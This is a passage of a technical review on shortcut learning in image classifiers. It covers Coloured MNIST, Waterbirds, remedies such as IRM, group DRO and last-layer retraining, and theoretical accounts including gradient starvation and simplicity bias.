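People can also recognise an object from a few broken pieces of its outline. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks tried to recognise objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, in highly fragmented black-and-white pictures. The team's earlier paper, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), reported that people did well even with few fragments, while most of the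 networks did barely better than chance. Only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy.

Most of these tests treat shape as an outline, but people also see shape in shading, shadows and contours inside an object, especially from an unusual angle. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes 120,000 images made from three-dimensional computer models, which show objects with unfamiliar textures and from many viewpoints. Filled silhouettes have no shading, shadows or internal contours, so a test that uses them can underestimate how well people or networks use shape.

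In September 2026, a team led by Biyu He at New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, some were patches of texture without an outline, and some filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed its overall outline. No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

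Because many networks were tested, the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one design. But most networks are trained on few silhouettes, while people see them all their lives in shadows, signs and cartoons. The gap may therefore reflect the networks' poor perception of shape, their unfamiliarity with silhouettes, or both. This problem led Geirhos and colleagues to make mixed images.

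## Training experiments with a planted shortcut

In ordinary photographs most cues point to the same label, so it is hard to tell which ones a network has learned. Some researchers therefore build training data with a planted cue that predicts the label most of the time, then test the trained network on images where the cue points to the wrong label. They can judge from its mistakes how much the network relied on the cue. They can also change one part of the training and see whether the mistakes go away. The stars and moons were a small experiment of this kind. The two most widely used versions are coloured digits and birds pasted onto new backgrounds.

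### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made Coloured MNIST out of the handwritten digits of MNIST:

1. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one category and 5 to 9 as the other.
2. They switched the label of a random 25% of the images, so that even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time.
3. They coloured each digit red or green to go with its final label. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training set, in 90% in a second training set, and in only 10% of the test images.

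A rule that uses only the colour therefore scores 85% on average in training and 10% on the test.

| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network did far worse on the test than guessing, so it must have relied mainly on colour. In the training images, colour was right more often than shape, and a person who knew nothing about digits and saw only those images would have relied on it too. Coloured MNIST therefore shows that ordinary training picks up a planted cue that is more accurate than the intended one. It can't show whether a network would rely on a less accurate cue that is easier to learn.

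### Looking for a rule that holds in every training set

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, uses the fact that the colour is less reliable in one training set than in the other. It looks for a rule that is the best one in both sets at once. In its practical form, the training program chooses the network Φ to

minimise Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + *λ* (d*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²],

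where *R*ₑ is the average loss on training set *e* and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The number *w* multiplies the network's output. If making the output a little larger or smaller would reduce the loss on one of the sets, the derivative is not zero and the network pays a penalty.

A network that uses only colour has the lowest loss when its confidence equals the share of images on which colour is right. Measured as the logarithm of the odds, the best output is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the 90% set and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the 80% set. No single output is best in both, so a colour rule always incurs a penalty. A shape rule incurs none, because shape is right 75% of the time in each set and an output of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 is best in both.

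IRM raised the test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, close to the 73.0% of the network that never saw colour. The same images and the same kind of network can therefore produce a rule based mostly on shape. But the method has proved fragile. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to another version of coloured MNIST, where IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a network trained on grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the cues, making colour the stable one and the digit the unreliable one. This is the same problem in principle, but the swap made the failures of IRM's practical version easier to see. Part of IRM's success on the original task may therefore depend on how this particular network handles digits and colours.

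### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds benchmark by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another collection. They labelled gulls, pelicans, ducks and similar species "waterbird" and all others "landbird", so the intended cue, the bird itself, always matches the label. The planted cue is the background. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are in front of an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds are in front of a forest.

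Sagawa and colleagues give a total of 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the sizes of all four groups, though with both the kinds of bird and the backgrounds swapped. The corrected counts are:

| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
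| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Of the 4,795 images, 4,555 (3,498 + 1,057) show a bird on its usual background and 240 do not. A rule that uses only the background gets 95.0% of the images right and all 240 exceptions wrong. It would also score 95% on an i.i.d. test.

For this reason Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the network classifies least accurately. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. In the test images they put each kind of bird on land and on water equally often, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few exceptions to measure accuracy on them. They weight the four accuracies by the training proportions to get an average comparable to an i.i.d. score.

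A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds in the usual way classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on the test set was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network was not relying on the background alone, since it classified more than half of even its worst group correctly. But the average gives almost no indication of the 40% error rate on that group.

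### Training on the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

minimise over *θ* the maximum over groups *g* of [average loss on group *g*].

The program keeps a weight for each group. At every step it increases the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and gives heavily weighted groups more influence on the parameters. It needs a group label for every training image, but not for the test images.

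At first this did not work reliably. A large network can memorise all its training images, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so weighting the groups differently has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either by penalising large parameters much more strongly or by stopping after one pass through the data.

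| Limit on fitting | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

After one pass of ordinary training, the network behaved much like the background rule, with a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. With longer training, it also learned to use the birds, at least in part. Group DRO with the same limits did far better on the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues also gave extra priority to small groups and tuned all the settings, its worst-group accuracy reached 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, as expected if the network stopped using a cue that usually helps.

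Much of this gain does not depend on the details of group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues discarded images at random until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 56 images in each of four groups, or 224 in total, less than 5% of the data. Ordinary training on these images gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO in their runs, a difference well within the margin of error. A network pretrained on ImageNet evidently needs few images to learn to tell the two kinds of bird apart, provided the background doesn't predict which kind is shown.

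Idrissi and colleagues also got 85.5% worst-group accuracy from ordinary training on the full data, where Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0%. They tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. A low worst-group figure for ordinary training therefore partly reflects how its settings were chosen. But choosing settings this way requires someone to have already identified the shortcut and labelled images accordingly. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of the seven methods, averaged over four benchmarks, fell by 10 to 24 percentage points.

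Newer remedies are designed to reduce the labelling. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector to separate birds from backgrounds, using 287 images that a person marked by hand in a little over four hours. Someone still has to know that the background is the problem.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds in a forest may never have learned what a waterbird looks like. Alternatively, it may have learned this and then given the forest more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a simple way to investigate. The last layer of a classifier only adds up the outputs of the layer before it, with a weight for each, to produce the scores. So they:

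1. trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way;
2. threw away its last layer and left all the others unchanged;
3. took an equal number of validation images from each of the four groups;
4. fitted a new last layer to those images.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the best published figure for group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The earlier layers had not been trained on any new images, so they already encoded whatever the new last layer used to recognise the birds.

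Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on the same birds against plain grey, where the background cannot mislead.

| Training images | Worst group, usual test | Worst group, birds on grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

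When the background was removed, all the networks recognised the birds about equally well, even the one trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network seems to have processed the two cues almost separately and added them at the end. It misclassifies a waterbird in a forest when the forest contributes more to the sum than the bird does.

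The network in the bottom row had trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned to associate lakes with waterbirds from these images. Its worst-group accuracy on the usual test was still only 75.2%. Busy scenery can apparently lower the accuracy of a network that has not trained on it, so a low worst-group accuracy may not indicate a shortcut. The strongest evidence for a shortcut is therefore the comparison between the first two rows, where both networks had trained on scenery and only the correlation differed.

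The experiment does not show a built-in preference for backgrounds either. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, asking the network to identify the background and making the bird the unreliable cue. The network then relied too much on the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 93.1% when they removed the birds.

The networks had trained on ImageNet first and could have learned about birds there, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on a version of Coloured MNIST with five categories and five colours. When the colour matched the category in 99.5% of the training images, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%, and a new last layer raised it to 80.4%. When the colour always matched, a new last layer raised it from 0.0% to 77.3%. A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%.

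But a new last layer can sometimes get useful results from features that a network learned for another purpose, and one of their control experiments shows how often this happens. They stacked two pictures, with an easy digit, 0 or 1, on top and a harder picture below that determined the label. They trained one network on the stacked images and another on the top digits alone, then fitted new last layers to both. When the top digit had predicted the label perfectly in training, the network trained on stacked images did better on one of three tasks, in which the lower pictures were also digits (99% against 92%). The two networks did about equally well when the lower pictures were clothes, or cars and trucks, so there was little sign in those tasks that the first network had learned anything about the lower picture. When even 1% of the training images were exceptions to the pattern, the network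 trained on stacked images was ahead on all three tasks.

### Classifiers that model the whole image

The remedies so far need either labels for the shortcut or several training sets in which it varies. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tried to do without both by changing what the network learns. An ordinary classifier estimates *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of label *y* given image *x*, and once the background settles the answer, the loss gives it little reason to learn more. A generative classifier estimates *p*(*x*|*y*), how likely the image would be if the label were *y*, and then picks the label with the highest value of

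*p*(*x*|*y*) *p*(*y*).

To do this well it has to model the bird as well as the lake.

Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a model learns to estimate the random noise added to a picture, given the picture's label. To classify a new image, the program adds noise to it many times and uses the model to estimate that noise, first with the label "waterbird" and then with "landbird". It chooses the label that gives the smaller error.

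They trained every network from scratch and used no information about the shortcut, even to choose settings. In the table, the harder test is the worst group for Waterbirds and CelebA, a different hospital for Camelyon, and the worst region in later years for FMoW.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, i.i.d. | Ordinary, harder test | Generative, i.i.d. | Generative, harder test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
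| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

Generative classifiers showed their largest gain on Waterbirds, but CelebA gives better evidence that they avoid shortcuts. On Waterbirds they also did much better on the i.i.d. test, and Li, Kumar and Pathak found that their i.i.d. and worst-group scores followed the same trend as those of ordinary classifiers. The generative model may simply have learned more from a small dataset. On CelebA its worst-group accuracy was higher than its i.i.d. score would predict, which suggests that it learned a different rule. But ordinary training that drew equally from both categories reached almost the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA (68.9%, against 69.4% for the generative model),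 with a higher i.i.d. score.

The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone probably doesn't explain the diffusion model's advantage. Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied a simple artificial task with one intended cue, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and many irrelevant numbers. A linear generative classifier made almost no use of the shortcut after 16 examples, while an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands to reach that point. When they made the intended cue noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one. Its advantage therefore depends on the intended cue being very consistent, as it is by construction in Waterbirds. Li, Kumar and Pathak describe the computation needed to classify images this way as "impractically high" for now.

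### Remedies on data that nobody rigged

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contains a similar correlation that nobody planted. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to tell blond hair from dark. Of the 162,770 training images, only 1,387 show blond men, so being male is strong evidence against being blond. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 88.9%, and Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% by replacing the last layer. The results from Waterbirds carry over well to CelebA, but both datasets have two labels, one known shortcut and a group label for every image.

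Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. In another experiment, Sagawa and colleagues gave it a label for lipstick instead of sex, along with four irrelevant labels such as glasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the exact labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same settings.

The carry-over is weaker on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted new last layers to an ordinary ImageNet network, using pictures with swapped backgrounds, and reduced its dependence on the background with little loss of accuracy on the original photographs. Its reliance on texture was harder to reduce. A last layer fitted to the painted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues had reached by retraining the whole network. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary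 ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Reweighting the features the network already computes can therefore only partly correct its reliance on texture.

They also measured the shape bias of the network that had done best in Geirhos and colleagues' comparison, which was trained on painted and ordinary photographs and then on ordinary ones again. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below that of the ordinary network, so a greater tendency to choose shape over texture in mixed images does not explain why it was more robust.

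*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, is the broadest test of remedies. It compared ordinary training with eight special methods on seven collections of images. Each collection has several "domains", such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and a network trains on all but one and is tested on the one left out. Earlier papers had used different networks and different ways of choosing settings, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network, data augmentation and number of attempts. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

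No special method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The table shows accuracy on the hidden domain, averaged over each choice of hidden domain.

| Method | Images used to choose settings | Coloured MNIST | All seven collections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | training domains | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| IRM | training domains | 51.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | training domains | 52.0% | 65.5% |
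| Ordinary training | hidden domain | 58.5% | 68.9% |
| IRM | hidden domain | 70.2% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | hidden domain | 61.2% | 68.4% |

IRM's clear advantage on Coloured MNIST appeared only when its settings were chosen using images from the hidden domain, which nobody would have in a real application. This makes sense, because using colour gives a network a higher score on images from the training domains than using shape does. *Fishr* (2021) reports that IRM's published settings for Coloured MNIST came from a random search over 50 trials. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later compared methods on five of the collections, leaving out the two made from MNIST, and reported average accuracies of 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO.

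These comparisons do not contradict the results on Waterbirds, where the training data contain a few exceptions to the shortcut and group DRO is given labels that identify them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used whole domains as the groups, so a shortcut that holds in all of them would give group DRO nothing to correct. Although ordinary training matched the special methods, it correctly classified only 47.2% of the images in one collection and 41.2% in another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether this is "as good as it gets" or just as bad as every alternative. They add that it may be unreasonable to expect a network trained only on realistic pictures to recognise cartoons.

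### Traces of cameras and compression

Planted correlations are usually far stronger than natural ones. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) varied the strength of the planted correlation, using a cue that people can hardly see. Digital photographs carry faint traces of the camera that took them and of JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail. Ramos and colleagues had previously found such traces in the outputs of vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The 2026 study investigated whether encoders pick up these traces because the traces help to predict the label.

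They first measured how strongly compression settings are associated with categories in ImageNet, using Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). *V* was 0.047 for the usual version with 1,000 categories and 0.067 for a larger version with about 21,000. Encoders trained on the larger version carried more information about compression and cameras. But that version also has far more images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the stronger association was the cause.

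For a controlled test, the researchers planted a correlation between compression and image category. They defined 22 compression settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet category. They then made several versions of the dataset by recompressing every training image. Each image received its category's setting with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0% to 100% across versions, and a random setting otherwise. The correlation, measured by Cramér's *V*, was roughly equal to that probability. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested whether compression interfered with recognition. In one test, an image had the same compression as others in its category and different compression from the rest. In the other test, they reversed this. An encoder that ignored compression would score the same on both.

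As the planted correlation got stronger, accuracy rose on test images recompressed by the same rule as the training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not drop noticeably with weak correlations but fell with strong ones. When the correlation was 100%, the encoder's outputs grouped images more clearly by compression than by what they showed. Planting a link to compression also made the networks more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, so they had learned to use faint traces in general.

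The network trained on unaltered ImageNet could also identify compression settings better than one trained with the correlation removed, so the natural correlation is strong enough to affect what a network learns. Its effect on recognition seems small, even between tests designed to make the traces as helpful or as misleading as possible. For a ResNet-50 trained on computer-generated pictures of the ImageNet categories, the gap between the two tests was 2.0 percentage points for compression and 6.1 for resizing. Stojnić and colleagues describe these figures as comparable to those for real photographs.

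Camera settings are more visibly correlated with subject matter. Among about 40 million captioned web images that still had their camera data, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million images from this collection, in which the correlation (Cramér's *V*) was 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.396, and trained encoders to match the images with their captions. Camera differences harmed recognition most in the encoders trained on the set with the strongest correlation, and tended to harm it least in those trained on the set with the weakest. The natural correlation lies within the range they tested, so this result needs much less extrapolation than the one for compression.

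To reduce the sensitivity, they added random blur, colour changes and conversion to grey during training on ordinary ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on a test of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Hermann and colleagues had found that blur and colour distortion also make networks rely less on texture, so reduced sensitivity to camera traces may account for only part of the gain. A more specific remedy is to add a single layer to a finished encoder and train that layer to hide compression settings. This improved many encoders on the same tests, especially those most sensitive to the traces, but sometimes made less sensitive ones such as DINOv2 worse.

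## Theories of why training prefers shortcuts

A network's reliance on a shortcut is unsurprising when the shortcut predicts the label better than the intended cue does, as colour did in Coloured MNIST. Waterbirds is harder to explain, because networks trained in the usual way depend partly on the background even though it matches the label only 95% of the time. The bird always matches, so a rule based on it could bring the training loss closer to zero. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them based on problems small enough to analyse mathematically.

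### A worked example with two cues

Suppose each image consists of two numbers and has a label *y* of +1 or −1. The true cue, *x*₁, always equals *y*. The shortcut, *x*₂, equals 5*y* in 95% of the training images and −5*y* in the other 5%. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this problem for a shortcut of any size and reliability in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

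A logistic regression gives each image the score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Its loss on an image is ln(1 + e^(−*ys*)), the two-category version of cross-entropy. The model classifies every image correctly if *w*₁ is positive and *w*₂ = 0.

At each step, gradient descent adds to each weight *w*ᵢ the learning rate multiplied by

the average over the training images of [*y* *x*ᵢ × 1/(1 + e^(*ys*))].

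The last factor is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. If both weights start at zero, this factor is ½ for every image, so the averages are

- for the true cue: ½ × 1 = 0.5;
- for the shortcut: ½ × (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5) = ½ × 4.5 = 2.25.

After the first step, the shortcut's weight is therefore 4.5 times the true cue's. In an exception, the shortcut contributes 4.5 × 5 = 22.5 times as much towards the wrong answer as the true cue contributes towards the right one. The classifier gets every exception wrong, whatever the learning rate, and scores 95% on an i.i.d. test.

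The size of the shortcut matters as much as its reliability. If the shortcut had size 1 and were right just as often, it would get only 0.9 times the weight of the true cue, and the classifier would get every exception right after one step. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) makes the same comparison in a linear model with two cues. What the model learned changed when the shortcut's strength times 2*α* − 1 exceeded the true cue's strength, where *α* is the share of images on which the shortcut is right.

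The table continues the example with a learning rate of 0.1. The last column gives *ys* for an exception, and *ys* is positive when the answer is right.

| Steps | Weight on true cue | Weight on shortcut | *ys* for an exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −2.3 |
| about 240 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.31 | +2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.7 | 0.29 | +9.2 |

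For the first few steps, the classifier gets worse on the exceptions, the 5% of images that don't fit the shortcut. By then it is fairly confident about the other 95%, so those images have little further effect on the weights. The exceptions have a large effect because the classifier gets them badly wrong. They push the shortcut's weight down and the true cue's weight up, and after about 240 steps the classifier gets every image right. But the shortcut's weight levels off near 0.29 instead of returning to zero. After 1,000 steps, the classifier would still get an image wrong if its reversed shortcut had size 12 instead of 5.

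### Why the shortcut fades so slowly

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this process leads. If some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the weights towards the max-margin rule, which is the solution to

minimise ‖*w*‖² subject to *y*(*w*·*x*) ≥ 1 for every training image.

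In the example, the max-margin rule has the smallest weights that satisfy both *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ ≥ 1 and *w*₁ − 5*w*₂ ≥ 1, which are *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0. Training forever would therefore remove the shortcut's influence. However, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, while the distance from the max-margin rule shrinks only in proportion to 1/log *t*. By the time the loss is tiny, training has almost stopped changing the rule.

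Nagarajan and colleagues showed that reliance on the shortcut also fades more slowly when the shortcut agrees with the label more often. They call this a statistical skew, because it depends on how many images of each kind the training data contain. To test this in neural networks, they made two copies of each image in a set, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that didn't. They made a second training set by repeating the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. This added no new images, so any rule that fitted the first set also fitted the second. Networks trained on the second set still relied on the shortcut more than those trained on the first, with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

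The example also resembles training on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues' network relied almost entirely on the background at first and less later. But the example doesn't explain why the network still misclassified many exceptions in the test set after it had learned to classify every exception in the training data correctly.

### Memorising the exceptions

A classifier with many parameters can classify the exceptions in its training data correctly by memorising them. Nagarajan and colleagues explain why training might lead to such memorisation even if it continues forever. They converted images of digits into long lists of numbers, fitted max-margin rules to this data with no shortcut available, and found that the rules needed larger weights as the number of training images grew.

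Now add a shortcut that is right for most images. A rule that ignores it needs weights large enough to fit all the images, with a total size of ‖*w*_all‖. Another rule uses the shortcut for most images and needs other weights only to fit the few exceptions, with a total size of ‖*w*_min‖. Since the max-margin rule is the one with the smallest weights, it makes use of the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two sizes a geometric skew. For a shortcut of size 1, they proved that its weight is at least

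1 − 2√(‖*w*_min‖ / ‖*w*_all‖).

If the weights needed to fit the exceptions are a hundredth as large as those needed to fit everything, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers *ys* by at least 1.6, enough to overturn any answer with a margin of 1.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, found this behaviour in another linear task where the true cue predicts the label perfectly. The trained model used the shortcut for the images where it worked and overfitted to the rest. Its final training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so unfinished training can't explain the result. They also attribute this behaviour to gradient descent's tendency towards max-margin rules.

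Longer training reduces a statistical skew but not a geometric one, so the two call for different remedies. Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that, on the simple tasks they defined, linear classifiers do not rely on the shortcut when both skews are absent. Their claim that the necessary weights grow with the number of images rests on measurements, not a proof. Their theorems do not cover deep networks, but some of their experiments do. In one, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and label. Tinting all the test photographs green lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which a person looking for an obvious shortcut would probably miss.

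### Gradient starvation

In the worked example, the average that determines how fast the true cue's weight grows falls from 0.5 at the first step to about 0.10 after ten steps. The shortcut has already made most images easy, so they contribute little to further learning. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

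In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and learning one affects how the network learns the other. The proof assumes two categories and two features. It also treats the network as a linear function of its parameters, an approximation that holds for extremely wide networks whose parameters barely change during training.

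One illustration is a network trained on a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, its loss is near zero and nothing pushes it to learn chess. On this view, learning the shortcut is harmful only because the network then learns nothing else.

This suggests a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large parameters with a penalty on large outputs, (*λ*/2)‖*ŷ*‖², where *ŷ* is the network's scores. This penalty stops the network from reducing its loss by becoming extremely confident based on one cue. On Coloured MNIST, test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

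Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the Coloured MNIST networks on coloured images without digits, where the colour indicated the wrong label. The ordinary network and the one trained with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule, but the second was less confident about colour and had learned the digits too. This supports their explanation, but they chose the settings for Coloured MNIST using test images, and the version of spectral decoupling used on CelebA had four settings to tune. The gains are therefore better evidence about the mechanism than about how well the remedy would work against an unknown shortcut.

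Gradient starvation was also one of the reasons why Li, Kumar and Pathak turned to generative classifiers.

### Simplicity bias

The two cues in the worked example are equally simple, since a straight line separates the categories using either one. In photographs, the intended cue is probably far more complicated than the shortcut. Training tends to settle on simple rules before, or instead of, complex ones. This tendency, called simplicity bias, is a common explanation for why huge networks don't overfit more than they do. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its disadvantages in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

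Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary that best uses it. A linear cue needs one piece. In a "5-slab" cue, the two categories alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces. Networks trained on data with one linear cue and many 5-slab cues, all perfectly predictive, used only the linear one. Randomising all the 5-slab cues did not change the networks' answers, while randomising the linear cue reduced them to guessing. Shah and colleagues also proved that training gives the simple cue a far larger weight than the complex one in a network with one hidden layer and a similar dataset.

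They then built a version with images, each showing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A 0 always appeared above a car, and a 1 always appeared above a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, classified these images perfectly using only the digits, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

In these experiments the simple cue was always right, so the networks could fit the training data without learning anything else. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues combined a linear cue that could be right at most 95% of the time with several more complex 7-slab cues that were always right. Networks trained on the 7-slab cues alone reached 100% on the test. With the linear cue added, they relied on it entirely and scored about 94% to 95%, even after a search over many training settings. Simplicity bias therefore lowered even the i.i.d.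 score, which a shortcut by definition does not do. Combining several networks or training them on adversarial examples did not make them use the complex cues.

It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary photographs. Nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise a bird or a lake, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real shortcuts are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The bias may also be less absolute than the digit experiment suggests. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph task and reports finding networks that use the photographs. Its method treats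 a network's top-ranked spectral components as its most important features.

### Predictive cues and available cues

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that the other accounts tend to mix. A cue's predictivity is how often it indicates the right label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the image, which depends on factors such as its size and how many layers of transformation hide it. They generated data that let them vary the two independently, and compared each network with the statistically best classifier, because that classifier may also rely on the shortcut to some extent.

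When two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the more available cue even when it was right less often. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In a test with images, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the category, and a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive.

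For a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for the direction of the bias:

sign[(*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)].

Here *a* is a cue's availability and *μ* increases with its predictivity. A positive result means a bias towards the more available cue. For example, *μ* is 1.04 for a cue that is right 85% of the time and 1.28 for one that is right 90%. If the less predictive cue is four times as available, the comparison is 4 × 1.04 = 4.16 against 1 × 1.28 = 1.28, so the network is biased towards the less predictive cue.

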